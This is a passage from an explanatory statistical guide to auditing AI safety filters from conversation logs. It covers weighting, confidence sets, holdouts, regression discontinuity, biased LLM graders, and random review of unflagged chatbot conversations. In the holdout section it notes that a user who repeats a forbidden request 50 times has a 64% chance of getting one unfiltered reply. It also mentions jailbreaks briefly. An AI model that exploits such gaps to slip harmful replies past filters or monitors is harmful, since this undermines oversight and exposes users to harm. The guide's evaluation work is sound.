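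A uniform sample also misses very rare failures. Williams and colleagues note that a simulation of one million conversations is unlikely to include a failure that occurs once in 10 million. They suggest skewing future samples towards conversations where misbehaviour is more likely and correcting for the bias. To make that correction, OpenAI would have to record each conversation's chance of selection when it draws the sample. Nobody can work out that chance afterwards for prompts picked because a model had failed on them.

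## How precise the estimate is: uncertain treated shares and sample sizes

Weighting removes the bias that the sampling introduced, but an estimate from 8,000 conversations still depends on which ones the reviewers happened to draw. The ATE is even less certain if the analyst knows the treated share p only roughly, as an outside auditor might. Grading more conversations reduces the uncertainty from sampling but not the uncertainty from p.

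### When the treated share is known only roughly

Since the ATE is p × ATT + (1 − p) × ATU, it is a straight line in p. For the invented service, in percentage points, the line is

ATE = −1.8125 − 4.6875 × p

If the auditor knows only that p is between 2% and 8%, the ATE is between −1.91 and −2.19 points. The upper bound on p is four times the lower bound, but the ATE changes by only 0.28 points because most conversations are untreated in either case, so the ATU gets most of the weight.

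That range would be the whole uncertainty if the auditor knew the ATT and the ATU exactly, but she has only estimates of them. The usual measure of an estimate's precision is its standard error, the typical distance between an estimate and the average of such estimates over repeated samples. An ordinary 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the estimate. Song and Yu combine the two kinds of uncertainty in one confidence set. They test each candidate value for the ATE at every admissible p, using the estimate and standard error for that p, and discard the candidate only if the test rejects it at every one. The result is the same as joining together the ordinary intervals computed at each p.

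| Illustration: what the auditor knows of p | Estimated ATE | 95% confidence set |
|---|---|---|
| It is 4% | −2.00 | −2.66 to −1.34 |
| It is between 2% and 8% | −2.19 to −1.91 | −2.88 to −1.26 |
| Nothing | −6.50 to −1.81 | −8.33 to −1.17 |

Even the auditor who knows nothing about p can conclude that filtering all traffic would reduce harm.

The set contains the true ATE at least 95% of the time in large samples, because the true p is one of the values tried. It may contain it more often than that, and Song and Yu considered a less cautious cut-off, but it would have required another tuning choice and much more computation. In their simulations, the tests behind the set wrongly rejected the true ATE in 5.1% to 5.6% of samples when the covariates were discrete, close to the intended 5%. With a continuous covariate and 500 observations, the rate reached 8.2%, so the set can be somewhat too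 narrow in small samples.

Not knowing p matters more as the sample grows. With p known only to be between 2% and 8%, the confidence set is 22% wider at 8,000 conversations than it would be if p were known, and it would be 68% wider at 80,000.

An auditor who can't get the full count can often estimate p with little effort, since nobody has to grade a conversation to see whether the filter acted on it. If the company gives her the treatment status of 1,000 randomly drawn conversations, without the text, her estimate of p has a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points. This uncertainty adds (ATT − ATU)² × p × (1 − p) / 1,000 to the variance of the ATE estimate, which raises its standard error from 0.339 to 0.340 points. Asking for those records is a much better use of her time than arguing over a plausible range for p.

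The ATT is free of this problem only if reviewers sampled by treatment alone. If they filled a quota for each combination of treatment and risk, the ATT depends on the high-risk share of the treated traffic, h, and equals −0.5 − 7.5 × h points. An auditor who knows only that h is between 70% and 90% can place the ATT between −5.75 and −7.25 points. Song and Yu's confidence set also covers this case, using a list of population shares instead of the single p.

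### How far the share can move before the answer changes

Sometimes an analyst has already reported an ATE for one value of p and wants to know whether it would hold for others, say because the filter's threshold has changed or another service uses the same filter. She can choose a tolerance and ask which treated shares keep the ATE within it. In the invented service, starting from p = 4% and allowing a change of 10%, the answer is any share up to 8.3%. (This keeps each group's mix of risk levels fixed, which a new threshold would probably change as well.)

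Song and Yu estimate this range from a sample by testing each share. Their null hypothesis is that the ATE for that share differs from the reported one by more than the tolerance, and they include the share only if the data reject this. They also adjust for the number of tests, so that the chance of including even one wrong share is at most 5% in large samples. They call the result an anti-confidence set, and it shrinks when the data are noisy. An ordinary confidence set would include every share that the data can't rule out, so a small, noisy sample would seem to support a wider range than a large one.

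In one of their simulations, the ATE at a treated share of 10% was correct to within 20% for any share from 1% to 59%. With 500 observations, the method could confirm this only for shares from 7% to 15%, on average. With 1,000 observations, it could do so for shares from 1% to 39%. When they reduced the tolerance from 20% to 10%, the method could not confirm any share other than 10% at either sample size.

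How wide the range is depends on the gap between ATT and ATU. The gap is large in Song and Yu's simulated training programme, where the same covariates affect both enrolment and benefit. In the last preprint, from December 2021, a second set-up with a continuous covariate has the ATE falling from 4.92 to 2.90 as the enrolled share rises from 1% to 50%. A rough upper limit on enrolment helps a good deal here. If the researcher knew that no more than 5% had enrolled, this range would narrow to between 4.75 and 4.92. (Song and Yu published the paper in *The Econometrics Journal* in 2022.)

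In the job-training data, by contrast, the estimated gain in earnings is nearly $1,900 at every enrolled share that Song and Yu tried. Joining the ordinary confidence intervals over all shares from 5% to 90% gives a confidence set from $1,167 to $2,570. If the share were known to be 5%, the interval would start at $1,206, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from sampling. The anti-confidence set also shows that the share matters little, because with a tolerance of 2.9%, the estimate for a 5% share applies to every share from 1% to 99%.

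The 2.9% tolerance can be much finer than the estimate's standard error, which is 18% of its value, because most of that error shifts the ATE by a similar amount at every share. It therefore has little influence on a comparison between shares. Less reassuringly, the estimate was also stable because the covariates were only a handful of indicators for schooling, race or ethnicity, and age under 30. Under unconfoundedness, the ATT and the ATU can differ only if the treated and untreated groups have different mixes of recorded covariates, and so few covariates left little room for a gap. An analyst of a safety filter who gets a similarly stable estimate across shares should check whether her covariates include whatever the filter reacts to.

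### Dividing the draws between the two groups

Reviewers usually oversample treated conversations because there are few of them. Song and Yu point out that this reasoning is incomplete, because the precision of the estimate also depends on how much noise each group contributes. With n conversations in the sample and a treated share of q, the standard error is

√( [ J₁ / q + J₀ / (1 − q) ] / n )

where J₁ and J₀ measure the noise that the treated and untreated groups add. The best design draws each group in proportion to the square root of its noise:

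best q = √J₁ / (√J₁ + √J₀)

For the ATE, with covariates that fall into levels, the treated group's noise is

J₁ = Σ f(x)² × σ₁²(x) / f(x | D = 1) + p² × Var( τ(X) | D = 1 )

Here σ₁²(x) is the variance of the outcome among treated conversations at level x, which equals r × (1 − r) when the outcome is harm with rate r. The first term is large when a level is common in the traffic but rare in the treated group, because a few treated conversations then represent many. The second term is the uncertainty about the treated group's mix of levels. J₀ has the same form, with the untreated group's quantities and 1 − p. In the invented service, J₁ is 0.0169 and J₀ is 0.0290, so the best treated share is 43%.

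For the ATT, J₁ is the mean of σ₁²(X) over the treated group plus Var(τ(X) | D = 1), or 0.0176. The untreated group's noise is

J₀ = Σ f(x | D = 1)² × σ₀²(x) / f(x | D = 0)

which comes to 0.3296, almost 19 times as much. The best treated share is therefore only 19%.

| Illustration: treated conversations among 8,000 | Standard error of ATE | Standard error of ATT |
|---|---|---|
| 320 (random sample, 4%) | 0.75 | 0.99 |
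| 1,500 (best for ATT, 19%) | 0.40 | 0.79 |
| 3,460 (best for ATE, 43%) | 0.34 | 0.88 |
| 4,000 (equal groups, 50%) | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| 6,000 (75%) | 0.42 | 1.30 |

The standard errors are in percentage points and assume that p is known. To estimate the ATE as precisely as they can with 8,000 conversations split equally between treated and untreated, reviewers would need a random sample of about 39,000. For the ATT, they would need only about 9,000. Oversampling treated conversations therefore reduces the required sample much more for the ATE than for the ATT, even though reviewers do it to learn about the treated.

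Oversampling can also go too far. Song and Yu show that for the ATE it beats random sampling only if q lies between p and

(1 − p) × J₁ / [ (1 − p) × J₁ + p × J₀ ]

The upper limit is 93% in the invented service. The same algebra with the other J₁ and J₀ gives a limit of 56% for the ATT. If a team grades 6,000 treated conversations and 2,000 untreated ones, 75% of its sample is treated, so its estimate of the ATT is unbiased but less precise than a random sample would have given.

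In the job-training data, the two groups add almost equal noise, so the best treated share is very close to 50%. At p = 5%, any share from 5% to 95% improves on random sampling. Equal groups are a natural default when outcomes vary about as much in both groups and treatment depends little on the covariates. Reviewers who suspect otherwise can estimate J₁ and J₀ from a pilot sample or last month's audit. Rough estimates are enough, because the standard error changes slowly near the best design. Any treated share from 10% to 30% gives the ATT a standard error between 0.79 and 0.82.

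Changing the estimator offers less room to improve precision. Hahn and colleagues show that adjusting for the covariates gives the same large-sample variance as adjusting for the propensity score, for both the ATE and the ATT. They also note that sampling by treatment status changes the variance of the ATT estimate but doesn't bias it.

### Where the noise comes from

The variance of an estimate is the square of its standard error, and it can be divided among the parts of the sample that produce it. For equal groups of 4,000, the division is:

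| Illustration: source | Conversations graded | Share of ATE variance | Share of ATT variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated, low-risk | 800 | 35% | 0.3% |
| Treated, high-risk | 3,200 | 2% | 4.5% |
| Untreated, low-risk | 3,300 | 17% | 0.1% |
| Untreated, high-risk | 700 | 45% | 95% |
| Uncertain mix of risk levels | | 2% | 0.3% |

Nearly all the uncertainty in the ATT comes from the 700 untreated high-risk conversations. They supply the comparison for four-fifths of the treated group, and harm varies most among them. A random sample of 8,000 would include 1,344 such conversations, so sampling equal groups instead cuts their number almost in half. The 3,200 treated high-risk conversations make up 40% of those graded but add very little noise to either estimate.

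Reviewers can choose untreated conversations by risk without biasing the ATT, so they can focus on the ones that make the estimate more precise. In the table below, the 4,000 treated conversations are drawn at random, and only the untreated half of the sample varies.

| Illustration: untreated conversations graded | Standard error of ATT | Standard error of ATE |
|---|---|---|
| 3,300 low-risk, 700 high-risk (random) | 0.93 | 0.34 |
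| 2,000 low-risk, 2,000 high-risk | 0.58 | 0.30 |
| 306 low-risk, 3,694 high-risk | 0.46 | 0.51 |

The last row is the best division of the untreated half for the ATT. It halves the standard error with no extra grading. The 95% interval around the 2,600 harmful replies averted by the filter narrows from 1,870–3,330 to 2,240–2,960. But this division makes the ATE less precise, because only 306 conversations now represent most of the untreated traffic. An even split between risk levels improves both estimates, so it is better for a team that needs both. For the ATE, the analyst must then take the untreated group's true mix of risk levels from the full log.

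If reviewers could also change the number of treated conversations they grade, they would reduce it to about 2,700 and grade 5,300 untreated ones, mostly high-risk. The ATT's standard error would fall only a little further, to 0.44.

All these figures come from large-sample formulas, which can fail badly when harmful replies are few. A random sample of 8,000 would contain 64 treated low-risk conversations, and with a harm rate of 0.5% there is a 73% chance that none of them is harmful. The analyst would then estimate both the harm rate and its variance in that cell as zero, and report a standard error for the ATE of about 0.26 points when the true one is 0.75. With 800 such conversations, as in the equal-groups design, the chance of finding no harm is about 2%. Counting the harmful replies in each heavily weighted cell is a useful check before trusting a standard error.

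### Effective sample size

Statistical software often summarises the cost of unequal weights in a single number. *weightflow* (2026), which describes an R package for survey weighting, gives the usual formula, due to the statistician Leslie Kish:

effective sample size = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

The effective sample size equals the actual sample size when all the weights are equal, and it shrinks as the weights vary more. Dividing the actual size by the effective size gives Kish's design effect, the factor by which unequal weights inflate the variance of a mean.

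With design weights of 0.08 and 1.92, the 8,000 sampled conversations have an effective size of 4,333. For estimating the overall harm rate, which depends almost entirely on the untreated conversations, this means roughly that oversampling wasted nearly half of the grading. But the effective size understates the precision for the ATE, which the same sample estimates about as well as a random sample of 39,000. The formula ignores that an effect is a difference between two groups, one of which would have been tiny in a random sample.

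Calculating the figure separately for each treatment group is more useful. *Power and Sample Size for Marginal Structural Models* (2020) derives a design effect of this kind for the weighted mean of one treatment group, as a way to plan sample sizes for causal studies. Without earlier data, a planner can approximate it from an assumed distribution of the covariates and of treatment given those covariates. In the invented service, with equal groups:

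| Illustration: weights used | Treated: effective size of 4,000 | Untreated: effective size of 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Combined weights for the ATE | 1,231 | 3,983 |
| Odds weights for the ATT | 4,000 | 1,079 |

The treated group's figure is low because 800 low-risk conversations carry four-fifths of its weight in the ATE. In the ATT, 700 high-risk conversations carry four-fifths of the untreated group's weight.

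These effective sample sizes are useful for spotting a weak comparison but less useful for calculating a standard error. *balance* (2023), which describes a Python package for correcting biased samples, notes that Kish's formula assumes no correlation between the weights and the outcome. Safety data usually violate this assumption because the odds weights are largest where harm is most common. Using the effective sizes in the ordinary formula understates the ATT's standard error (0.86 points instead of 0.93) and overstates the ATE's (0.36 instead of 0.34).

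### Resampling within the sampling groups

Once they have many covariates and fitted models, most analysts use the bootstrap instead of calculating these variances by hand. The bootstrap imitates repeated sampling by drawing many new samples, with replacement, from the original sample. The standard deviation of the estimates across these new samples serves as the standard error. *A survey of bootstrap methods in finite population sampling* (Mashreghi, Haziza and Léger, 2016) reviews versions designed for survey data.

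Bootstrap resampling has to follow the original sampling design. For the invented service, each replicate should contain 4,000 draws from the treated conversations and 4,000 from the untreated ones, because the reviewers fixed those numbers in advance. If they also set quotas by risk level, the analyst resamples within each risk level, and if the same users appear repeatedly, she resamples users rather than conversations. She refits the propensity and outcome models and recalculates the weights in every replicate, so that the standard error includes the uncertainty from those steps.

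If she instead draws 8,000 conversations from the pooled sample, the number of treated ones varies from replicate to replicate, typically by about 45, even though it was fixed in the real sample. With two groups this large, the standard error of the ATE barely changes. It can change more when quotas are small, since a group of 25 conversations could easily have 15 in one replicate and 35 in another.

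A more serious mistake is to draw from the pooled sample with probabilities proportional to the design weights. An analyst might do this so that each replicate resembles the traffic, but each replicate then contains only about 320 treated conversations, as if she had sampled the traffic at random. Her standard error for the ATE would be about 0.75 points, more than twice the correct one, because it would leave out the precision gained from oversampling.

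The precision of the estimate can also depend on the share of each group that reviewers grade. They drew a tenth of the treated conversations without replacement, so if the audit concerns only that month's traffic, part of the treated group's harm rate is known for certain. The standard error of that rate is then 0.19 points, where a simple bootstrap would give 0.20. For random sampling of a large fraction of each group, the R guide *bootstrap replicates* lists the Canty–Davison method as suitable and the simpler Rao–Wu method as unsuitable. Correcting for the sampled share hardly affects the ATT here, because the treated group contributes little of its variance, and the correction doesn't apply if the company wants to predict how the filter will perform on future traffic.

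No version of the bootstrap fixes empty cells. If none of the 64 treated low-risk conversations is harmful, none of the resampled ones will be either, so the estimated harm rate for that cell will be zero in every replicate.

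## What the weights cannot supply

Design weights only make each sampling group count in proportion to its share of the traffic. If no untreated conversation resembles the treated ones, counting each untreated conversation 240 times doesn't create a match. If graders mistake harmless replies for harmful ones, weighting scales up their mistakes too. And if nobody reads the conversations that escaped every flag, the harm in them counts as zero, whatever the weights. To fix these problems, a company usually has to change how it runs the filter or collects the log.

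### Filters that always act above a threshold

The invented filter acts at random within each risk level, but a real one may score each draft and act whenever the score reaches a fixed threshold, say 0.8. Overlap then fails completely, because the odds of treatment are infinite at or above the threshold and zero below it. The analyst has no treated and untreated drafts with similar odds of treatment to weight or match.

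The analyst may not notice the problem if she adjusts for the risk level but leaves out the score, because both treatment groups still contain high-risk conversations. Suppose the filter acts on the 16% of high-risk conversations with the highest scores and cuts their harm rate from 30% to 6%. Without the filter, high-risk conversations as a whole would have a harm rate of 10%, so the other 84% must have a rate of about 6.2%. The analyst compares 6% with 6.2% and concludes that the filter does almost nothing at high risk, although it reduced the harm rate by 24 percentage points in the conversations it acted on.

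### Releasing a few conversations at random

A company can restore overlap with a holdout, which leaves a small random share of the conversations above the threshold unfiltered. Suppose a threshold filter selects 40,000 conversations with the harm rates of the original example, 8.2% without treatment and 1.7% with it. A 2% holdout releases 800 of them. Because these 800 are chosen at random, the analyst can estimate the ATT of −6.5 points by comparing harm rates, without using covariates or assuming unconfoundedness. If reviewers grade the whole holdout and 4,000 filtered conversations, the standard error is about 0.99 points, close to the 0.93 of the equal-groups design.

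Reviewers have to sample the holdout separately. Its 800 conversations are untreated, and the usual rate of 1 in 240 would select only about three of them.

About 66 harmful replies would reach users, 52 of which the filter would have prevented. Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022), in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, raise this objection to experiments on social media, where leaving some users unmoderated exposes others to harmful posts. They add that malicious users could exploit the randomisation. If a chat service randomised each attempt separately, someone who submitted the same forbidden request 50 times would have a 64% chance of getting at least one unfiltered reply. The company can prevent this by giving repeated requests from one user the same assignment.

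Whether 52 harmful replies are acceptable depends on what they contain. A company might accept some additional insults but no additional instructions for making a weapon. It can exclude the most serious categories from the holdout, but then the estimate doesn't cover them.

### Keeping the unfiltered draft

An output filter inspects a draft before the user sees anything. If the company stores that draft, reviewers can grade it alongside the reply delivered in its place. In the sample's 4,000 treated conversations, they would find 328 harmful drafts and 68 harmful delivered replies, a difference of 6.5 percentage points. This comparison requires no untreated conversations and exposes no additional users to harmful replies.

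It is also more precise, because it compares each conversation with itself. If the filter never turns a harmless draft into a harmful reply, the standard error of the ATT is 0.39 points, less than half the holdout's. To estimate the ATU, the company can run the filter's rewriting step on drafts the filter let pass and have reviewers grade the results.

Some filters leave no complete draft. A filter that blocks the user's message acts before the model has written anything, and one that stops a reply partway leaves only a fragment. If the company still has the same model and settings, it can have the model write the missing text afterwards.

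A stored draft shows what the user would have read, but not what they would have done next. Someone who receives a refusal may give up, rephrase the request or go to another service, and someone who receives the harmful text may ask for more. These reactions don't matter if the outcome being measured is harm in a single reply. But if it is harm over the rest of the conversation, or what the user later does with the answer, the company also needs a holdout or a comparison at the threshold.

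### Comparing conversations on either side of the threshold

Conversations that score 0.799 and 0.801 are nearly alike, but the filter treats only one of them. Regression discontinuity uses this accident. The analyst estimates how the harm rate varies with the score on each side of the threshold and measures the jump between the two curves where they meet:

effect at the threshold = (harm rate just above) − (harm rate just below)

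This works only if the conversations would have had no such jump without the filter. It would fail if users could see their scores and reword their requests to score just below 0.8, because those users would collect on one side of the threshold. Analysts therefore check that the number of cases doesn't jump at the threshold, often with a test devised by the economist Justin McCrary.

Horta Ribeiro and his co-authors applied the method to a classifier that Facebook used against violence and incitement. Their data cover 412 million comments from June to August 2022. Facebook hid comments that scored above one threshold and deleted those above a higher one. Users' reports and other systems sometimes led to a different action, so crossing a threshold raised the chance of an intervention without making it certain. In this "fuzzy" version, the analyst divides the jump in the outcome by the jump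 in the probability of treatment. This gives the effect on comments near the threshold whose treatment depended on which side of it they fell on.

In threads with at most 20 earlier comments, deleting a comment reduced the number of later comments that Facebook hid or deleted by 0.95 (95% interval 0.30 to 1.59). Threads just below the threshold averaged 1.5 such comments. Users who had a comment deleted for the first time had 0.12 fewer comments hidden or deleted over the next week, about half the average of 0.23 just below the threshold. They also posted less that week, but by four weeks that difference was no longer significant. A stored copy of the deleted comment could not have shown these reactions. Hiding a comment had no significant effect.

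Two checks support the comparison. The McCrary test showed no sign of manipulation, and the same analysis of behaviour before the intervention showed no significant jumps. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues also cite an earlier study by TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker (2021), which used a sharp threshold to analyse algorithmic flagging on Wikipedia. Both studies are several years old and concern what people post, so they are precedents for the method but not evidence about filters on chat models.

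The estimate applies only at the threshold. The Facebook researchers note that hiding might have a stronger effect at a different score, and that their figure for deletion compares deleting a comment with hiding it, not with leaving it alone. For a chat filter, the conversations at the 0.8 threshold are usually the least dangerous of those treated, so the effect there probably understates the ATT. But that effect is the right figure for deciding whether to move the threshold slightly.

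### What sampling by treatment does at a threshold

With a sharp threshold, all conversations on the same side have the same treatment status and therefore the same chance of entering the sample. The jump in harm at the threshold is the same in the sample as in the traffic, so the analyst doesn't need design weights to estimate it.

Sampling by treatment status distorts the relative number of cases on each side of the threshold. Suppose 2,400 conversations fall in a narrow band just below the threshold and 2,400 in an equally wide band just above it. Reviewers who draw 1 in 240 untreated conversations and 1 in 10 treated ones get 10 from the lower band and 240 from the upper. The density of sampled cases jumps by a factor of 24, and a McCrary test on the sample would indicate manipulation that never happened. The analyst should run the test on the full log instead, since it needs only the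 scores and not the grades.

Those 10 conversations are also far too few to estimate a harm rate. As with the risk quotas for untreated conversations, reviewers can sample more heavily from conversations with scores near the threshold.

A fuzzy threshold does require the weights. If the filter treats 10% of conversations just below the threshold and 90% just above, the treated shares in the sample become 73% and 99.5%, and the jump in treatment shrinks from 80 points to 27. The jump in harm changes too. Dividing the jump in harm by the jump in treatment gives the wrong effect unless the exceptions to the threshold are unrelated to harm, which is unlikely if users' reports cause some of them. Weighting treated conversations by 0.08 and untreated ones by 1.92 restores both jumps.

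### Grading errors that differ between the groups

So far the graders have made no mistakes. Suppose instead that they recognise 90% of harmful replies, which is their sensitivity, and wrongly mark 1% of harmless replies as harmful. The rate they report is then

measured rate = false-alarm rate + (sensitivity − false-alarm rate) × true rate

If these error rates are the same in both treatment groups, the false alarms cancel in the difference and the estimated effect is 0.90 − 0.01 = 0.89 times the true effect, so the filter looks a little weaker than it is. If false alarms are more common among filtered replies, they no longer cancel.

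| Illustration: graders' errors | Harm rate with filter | Harm rate without filter | ATE | ATT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80% | 2.80% | −2.00 | −6.50 |
| 90% sensitivity, 1% false alarms | 1.71% | 3.49% | −1.78 | −5.79 |
| The same, but 3% false alarms on filtered replies | 3.70% | 3.49% | +0.20 | −3.82 |

Two additional false alarms per hundred harmless replies are enough to make a useful filter look harmful. If the filter treated every conversation, more than 99% of replies would be harmless, so each additional percentage point in the false-alarm rate adds almost one percentage point to the measured harm rate. The ATT keeps its sign because the treated conversations had much more harm to remove.

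*"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) proves a general version of this for any weighted contrast between cases. Errors unrelated to what the analyst is comparing shrink the contrast by a factor of sensitivity minus the false-alarm rate. Only errors that vary with what is being compared can create or reverse an effect.

The demonstration uses 1.25 million news comments that crowd workers had rated for toxicity. Claude Haiku 5.5, a language model made by Anthropic, flagged 12% of the non-toxic comments without a "you" and 51% of those with four or more second-person words. For a single human rater, the figures were 6% and 10%. People say "you" more often deep in a thread, where they are answering someone. Under Haiku's labels, toxicity therefore rose by 0.93 percentage points with each level of reply, while under the crowd's labels it fell by 0.12. Rewriting "you" in the third person removed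 about two-thirds of the false rise, but telling Haiku that addressing someone is not in itself toxic made the false rise worse.

A grader's bias toward flagging second-person wording may matter less in chat logs. In a set of dialogues between people and chatbots, Haiku did not raise more false alarms overall on turns containing "you", although it flagged turns with three or more second-person words more often than turns with none. But a filter also changes the wording of replies in other ways, and those changes may affect the grades.

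An apology could sway a model that judges safety, and refusals often begin with one. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, asked 11 language models to judge which of two replies was safer. One reply was a copy of the other with an apology added in front, so the correct answer was always a tie. Nine models favoured the apology by net margins of 39 to 97 points, one was nearly neutral, and one favoured the version without it by 49 points. When the paired replies came from different models, adding apologies shifted the results by at most 15 points. The judges were models from 2024 and earlier, and they compared pairs of replies, whereas an audit would grade each reply alone. Even so, a judge that favours apologies could make a filter that apologises look better than it is, and a judge that prefers replies without them could make it look worse.

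A grader's high overall agreement with humans doesn't rule this out. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that judges that agreed more with humans were not necessarily less affected by such wording. In one of Yue and Vance's comparisons, a version of Haiku agreed with the crowd better than the open model Gemma 3 did, yet only Haiku's ratings showed toxicity rising with depth. The analyst has to compare the grader's sensitivity and false-alarm rate between treated and untreated conversations, preferably at each risk level.

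### Correcting machine grades with human ones

Prediction-powered inference combines many machine grades with a smaller number of human ones. For each treatment group, the analyst calculates

corrected rate = (mean machine grade) − (mean of machine grade minus human grade, over the conversations that humans also graded)

The last term measures how far the machine overstates harm. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) show that the result is unbiased whatever the machine's error rates, as long as humans grade a random sample from the same population. In the illustration, the machine overstates harm by 2.90 points with the filter and by 0.69 points without it. Subtracting these from 3.70% and 3.49% gives 0.80% and 2.80%, so the ATE is again −2.0 points.

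Each group needs its own human grades. If humans graded only unfiltered replies, the analyst would subtract 0.69 points from both rates, and the difference between them would still be +0.20. The Rogan–Gladen estimator, a classical alternative, subtracts the false-alarm rate from the measured rate and divides the result by sensitivity minus the false-alarm rate. If the analyst used the unfiltered replies' error rates for both groups, she would divide +0.20 by 0.89 and get slightly further from the true effect.

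Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a much more severe case when he compared two language models on biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Gemma 3 was truly 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. The table shows the differences when another model, Mistral Large, graded the answers.

| Method | Estimated difference, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
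| Uncorrected grades | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate human grades | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Only PPI++, a refinement of prediction-powered inference, got the sign right, though its interval did not contain the true value. The judge was very poor here. Its sensitivity minus its false-alarm rate was 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's, compared with 0.89 in the invented example. Fiedler recommends reporting this number for each group, with an interval for the difference between the two groups' numbers, and weakening the conclusion when either number is low or the difference is large.

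When harm is rare, adding machine grades can also make the estimate less precise. Suppose humans grade a random 500 of the 4,000 treated conversations, where the true harm rate is 1.7%, and a machine with a 3% false-alarm rate grades the rest. The corrected harm rate has a standard error of 0.85 points, compared with 0.58 from the 500 human grades alone. The machine's grades add noise because its false alarms outnumber the harmful replies. In a group with 8.2% harm and a 1% false-alarm rate, adding machine grades reduces the standard error from 1.23 points to 0.75.

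PPI++ deals with this by giving the machine grades less weight when they contribute little. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) explains that, in large samples, PPI++ then has at least as much statistical power as the human grades alone. The same paper describes software that requires at least 15 human labels, because the method can perform badly with very few. That minimum is much too low for a safety log, because 15 treated conversations would probably contain no harmful replies. It makes more sense to base the minimum on the number of harmful replies that humans have confirmed.

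Humans can concentrate on grading heavily weighted conversations or those where the machine seems likely to be wrong, instead of a uniform sample, as long as the company records each conversation's chance of human review. In the correction term, the analyst then divides each conversation's weight by that chance. Yue and Vance choose comments for human labelling this way. In their simulated audits with 1,000 to 8,000 labels, the intervals were three-quarters as wide as those from a method that used the same predictions but sampled uniformly. The analyst can't use human grades gathered from user complaints this way, because nobody knows how likely each conversation was to produce a complaint.

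The correction replaces the machine grader's standard with that of human graders. If human graders also judge a reply more leniently because it begins with an apology, the bias remains. They shouldn't be told which replies the filter wrote, though refusals are often easy to recognise.

### Reading conversations that nobody flagged

Many audits start from flagged conversations, so reviewers never see harm that the detectors missed. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) added a random review to such an audit of Ash, a chatbot for mental health support, using 10,000 conversations from September 2025 and 10,000 from December.

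A language model checked every conversation four times for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. It flagged 800, of which Ash's safety classifier had already caught 456. Clinicians read the other 344 and confirmed a risk in 80. The chatbot had given crisis resources, such as a hotline number, in 77 of these but not in the other three, which were all about self-harm without suicidal intent.

The paper reports this as a failure rate of 3 in 800, or 0.38%. The 800 are flagged conversations, most of which the classifier had already handled or the clinicians judged free of risk. Among the 80 confirmed cases that the classifier missed, the rate is 3.75%. Neither rate includes conversations that the language model failed to flag.

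The researchers therefore drew 600 conversations at random from the full 20,000 and gave them to clinicians who didn't know what the language model or the classifier had decided. The clinicians found six conversations with a risk, and the chatbot had provided crisis resources in all six. A count of zero failures doesn't mean a failure rate of zero. If the true rate is r, the chance of seeing no failure in n random conversations is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for r gives approximately

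upper 95% bound = 3 / n

If a sample of 600 conversations contains no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.50%. At any higher rate, more than 95% of such samples would contain at least one failure.

The bound is loose, allowing up to 100 failures among the 20,000 conversations, where the flagged review had found three. It is close to the 0.38% only by coincidence, because the bound is a ceiling for all conversations and 0.38% is the rate among the flagged ones. It is also of little use for estimating the failure rate among users at risk, since the sample contained only six of them. The exact version of the same calculation for six cases gives an upper bound of 39%, so the chatbot could fail more than a third of such users and still have passed this test.

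Stamatis and colleagues also estimate that the 20,000 conversations contain between 3 and about 5.5 failures in total. They divide the three failures they found by the language model's sensitivity. The model flagged all six risky conversations in the random sample, which gives a sensitivity of 100% with a lower limit of 54%. The estimate assumes that the model flags the chatbot's failures as often as other risky conversations. This is probably false, because an indirect or coded remark that the chatbot misses is also harder for another language model to detect. The bound of 0.50% doesn't depend on this assumption.

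The estimate depends on the clinicians being right and the sample representing the users of interest. All the conversations came from users who had agreed to share their data for research, and the authors warn that these users may differ from the rest. Four of the six authors work for the company that makes Ash, which is a reason for an outside team to repeat the review.

Lowering the upper bound to 0.01% would take 30,000 conversations without a failure, and a single failure among 600 would raise the bound from 0.50% to about 0.79%. Even a bound of 0.50% allows for up to 4,800 failures among the 960,000 conversations that the invented filter lets pass. Reviewers can use their time better by reading more of the conversations that scored just below the flagging threshold and fewer of those that scored near zero, then weighting the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

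## A study of refusals in deployed models

Analysts can use the same methods to estimate the drawbacks of safety measures from logs. Kireyev (2026), a researcher at the London School of Economics, asks in the preprint *RAW* how often a refusal ends a conversation that would otherwise have continued. The treatment D is 1 if the model's first reply refuses the request, and the outcome Y is 1 if the user then sends another message. A negative effect means that refusals make users less likely to continue. The study doesn't measure whether the refusals prevented harm.

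### The same prompt, refused and answered

A language model's output is partly random, so it can refuse a prompt in one conversation and answer the identical prompt in another. Kireyev treats this as a natural experiment. The model's only input for its first reply is the user's message and any fixed instructions the service adds. Two conversations that open with the same words therefore have the same chance of a refusal, whoever the users are, whereas in most observational studies researchers don't know so exactly what determines the treatment.

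But most prompts occur only once in a log, so the study also has to compare similar prompts. It describes each prompt by a risk score from OpenAI's moderation classifier and an embedding, a list of 1,024 numbers that is similar for messages with similar meanings. Unconfoundedness then requires these covariates to capture everything in the message that affects both the refusal and the user's willingness to continue. This assumption would fail if the wording of a jailbreak (a prompt written to get around the model's restrictions) affected whether the model refused, the embedding did not capture that wording, and people who write jailbreaks gave up less easily than others.

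The conversations come from WildChat and from LMSYS-Chat-1M, which was collected in 2023 on a public demonstration site with many models. Kireyev analyses one model on one pool of conversations at a time and calls each combination a cell. There are 15 models and 19 cells, because four GPT models appear in two pools. A language model labels the refusals, which costs about $0.30 per 1,000 conversations. The main estimator is AIPW, with machine-learning models for the propensity and the outcome. Kireyev checks the results with several matching and trimming methods.

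### Which refusals the estimates cover

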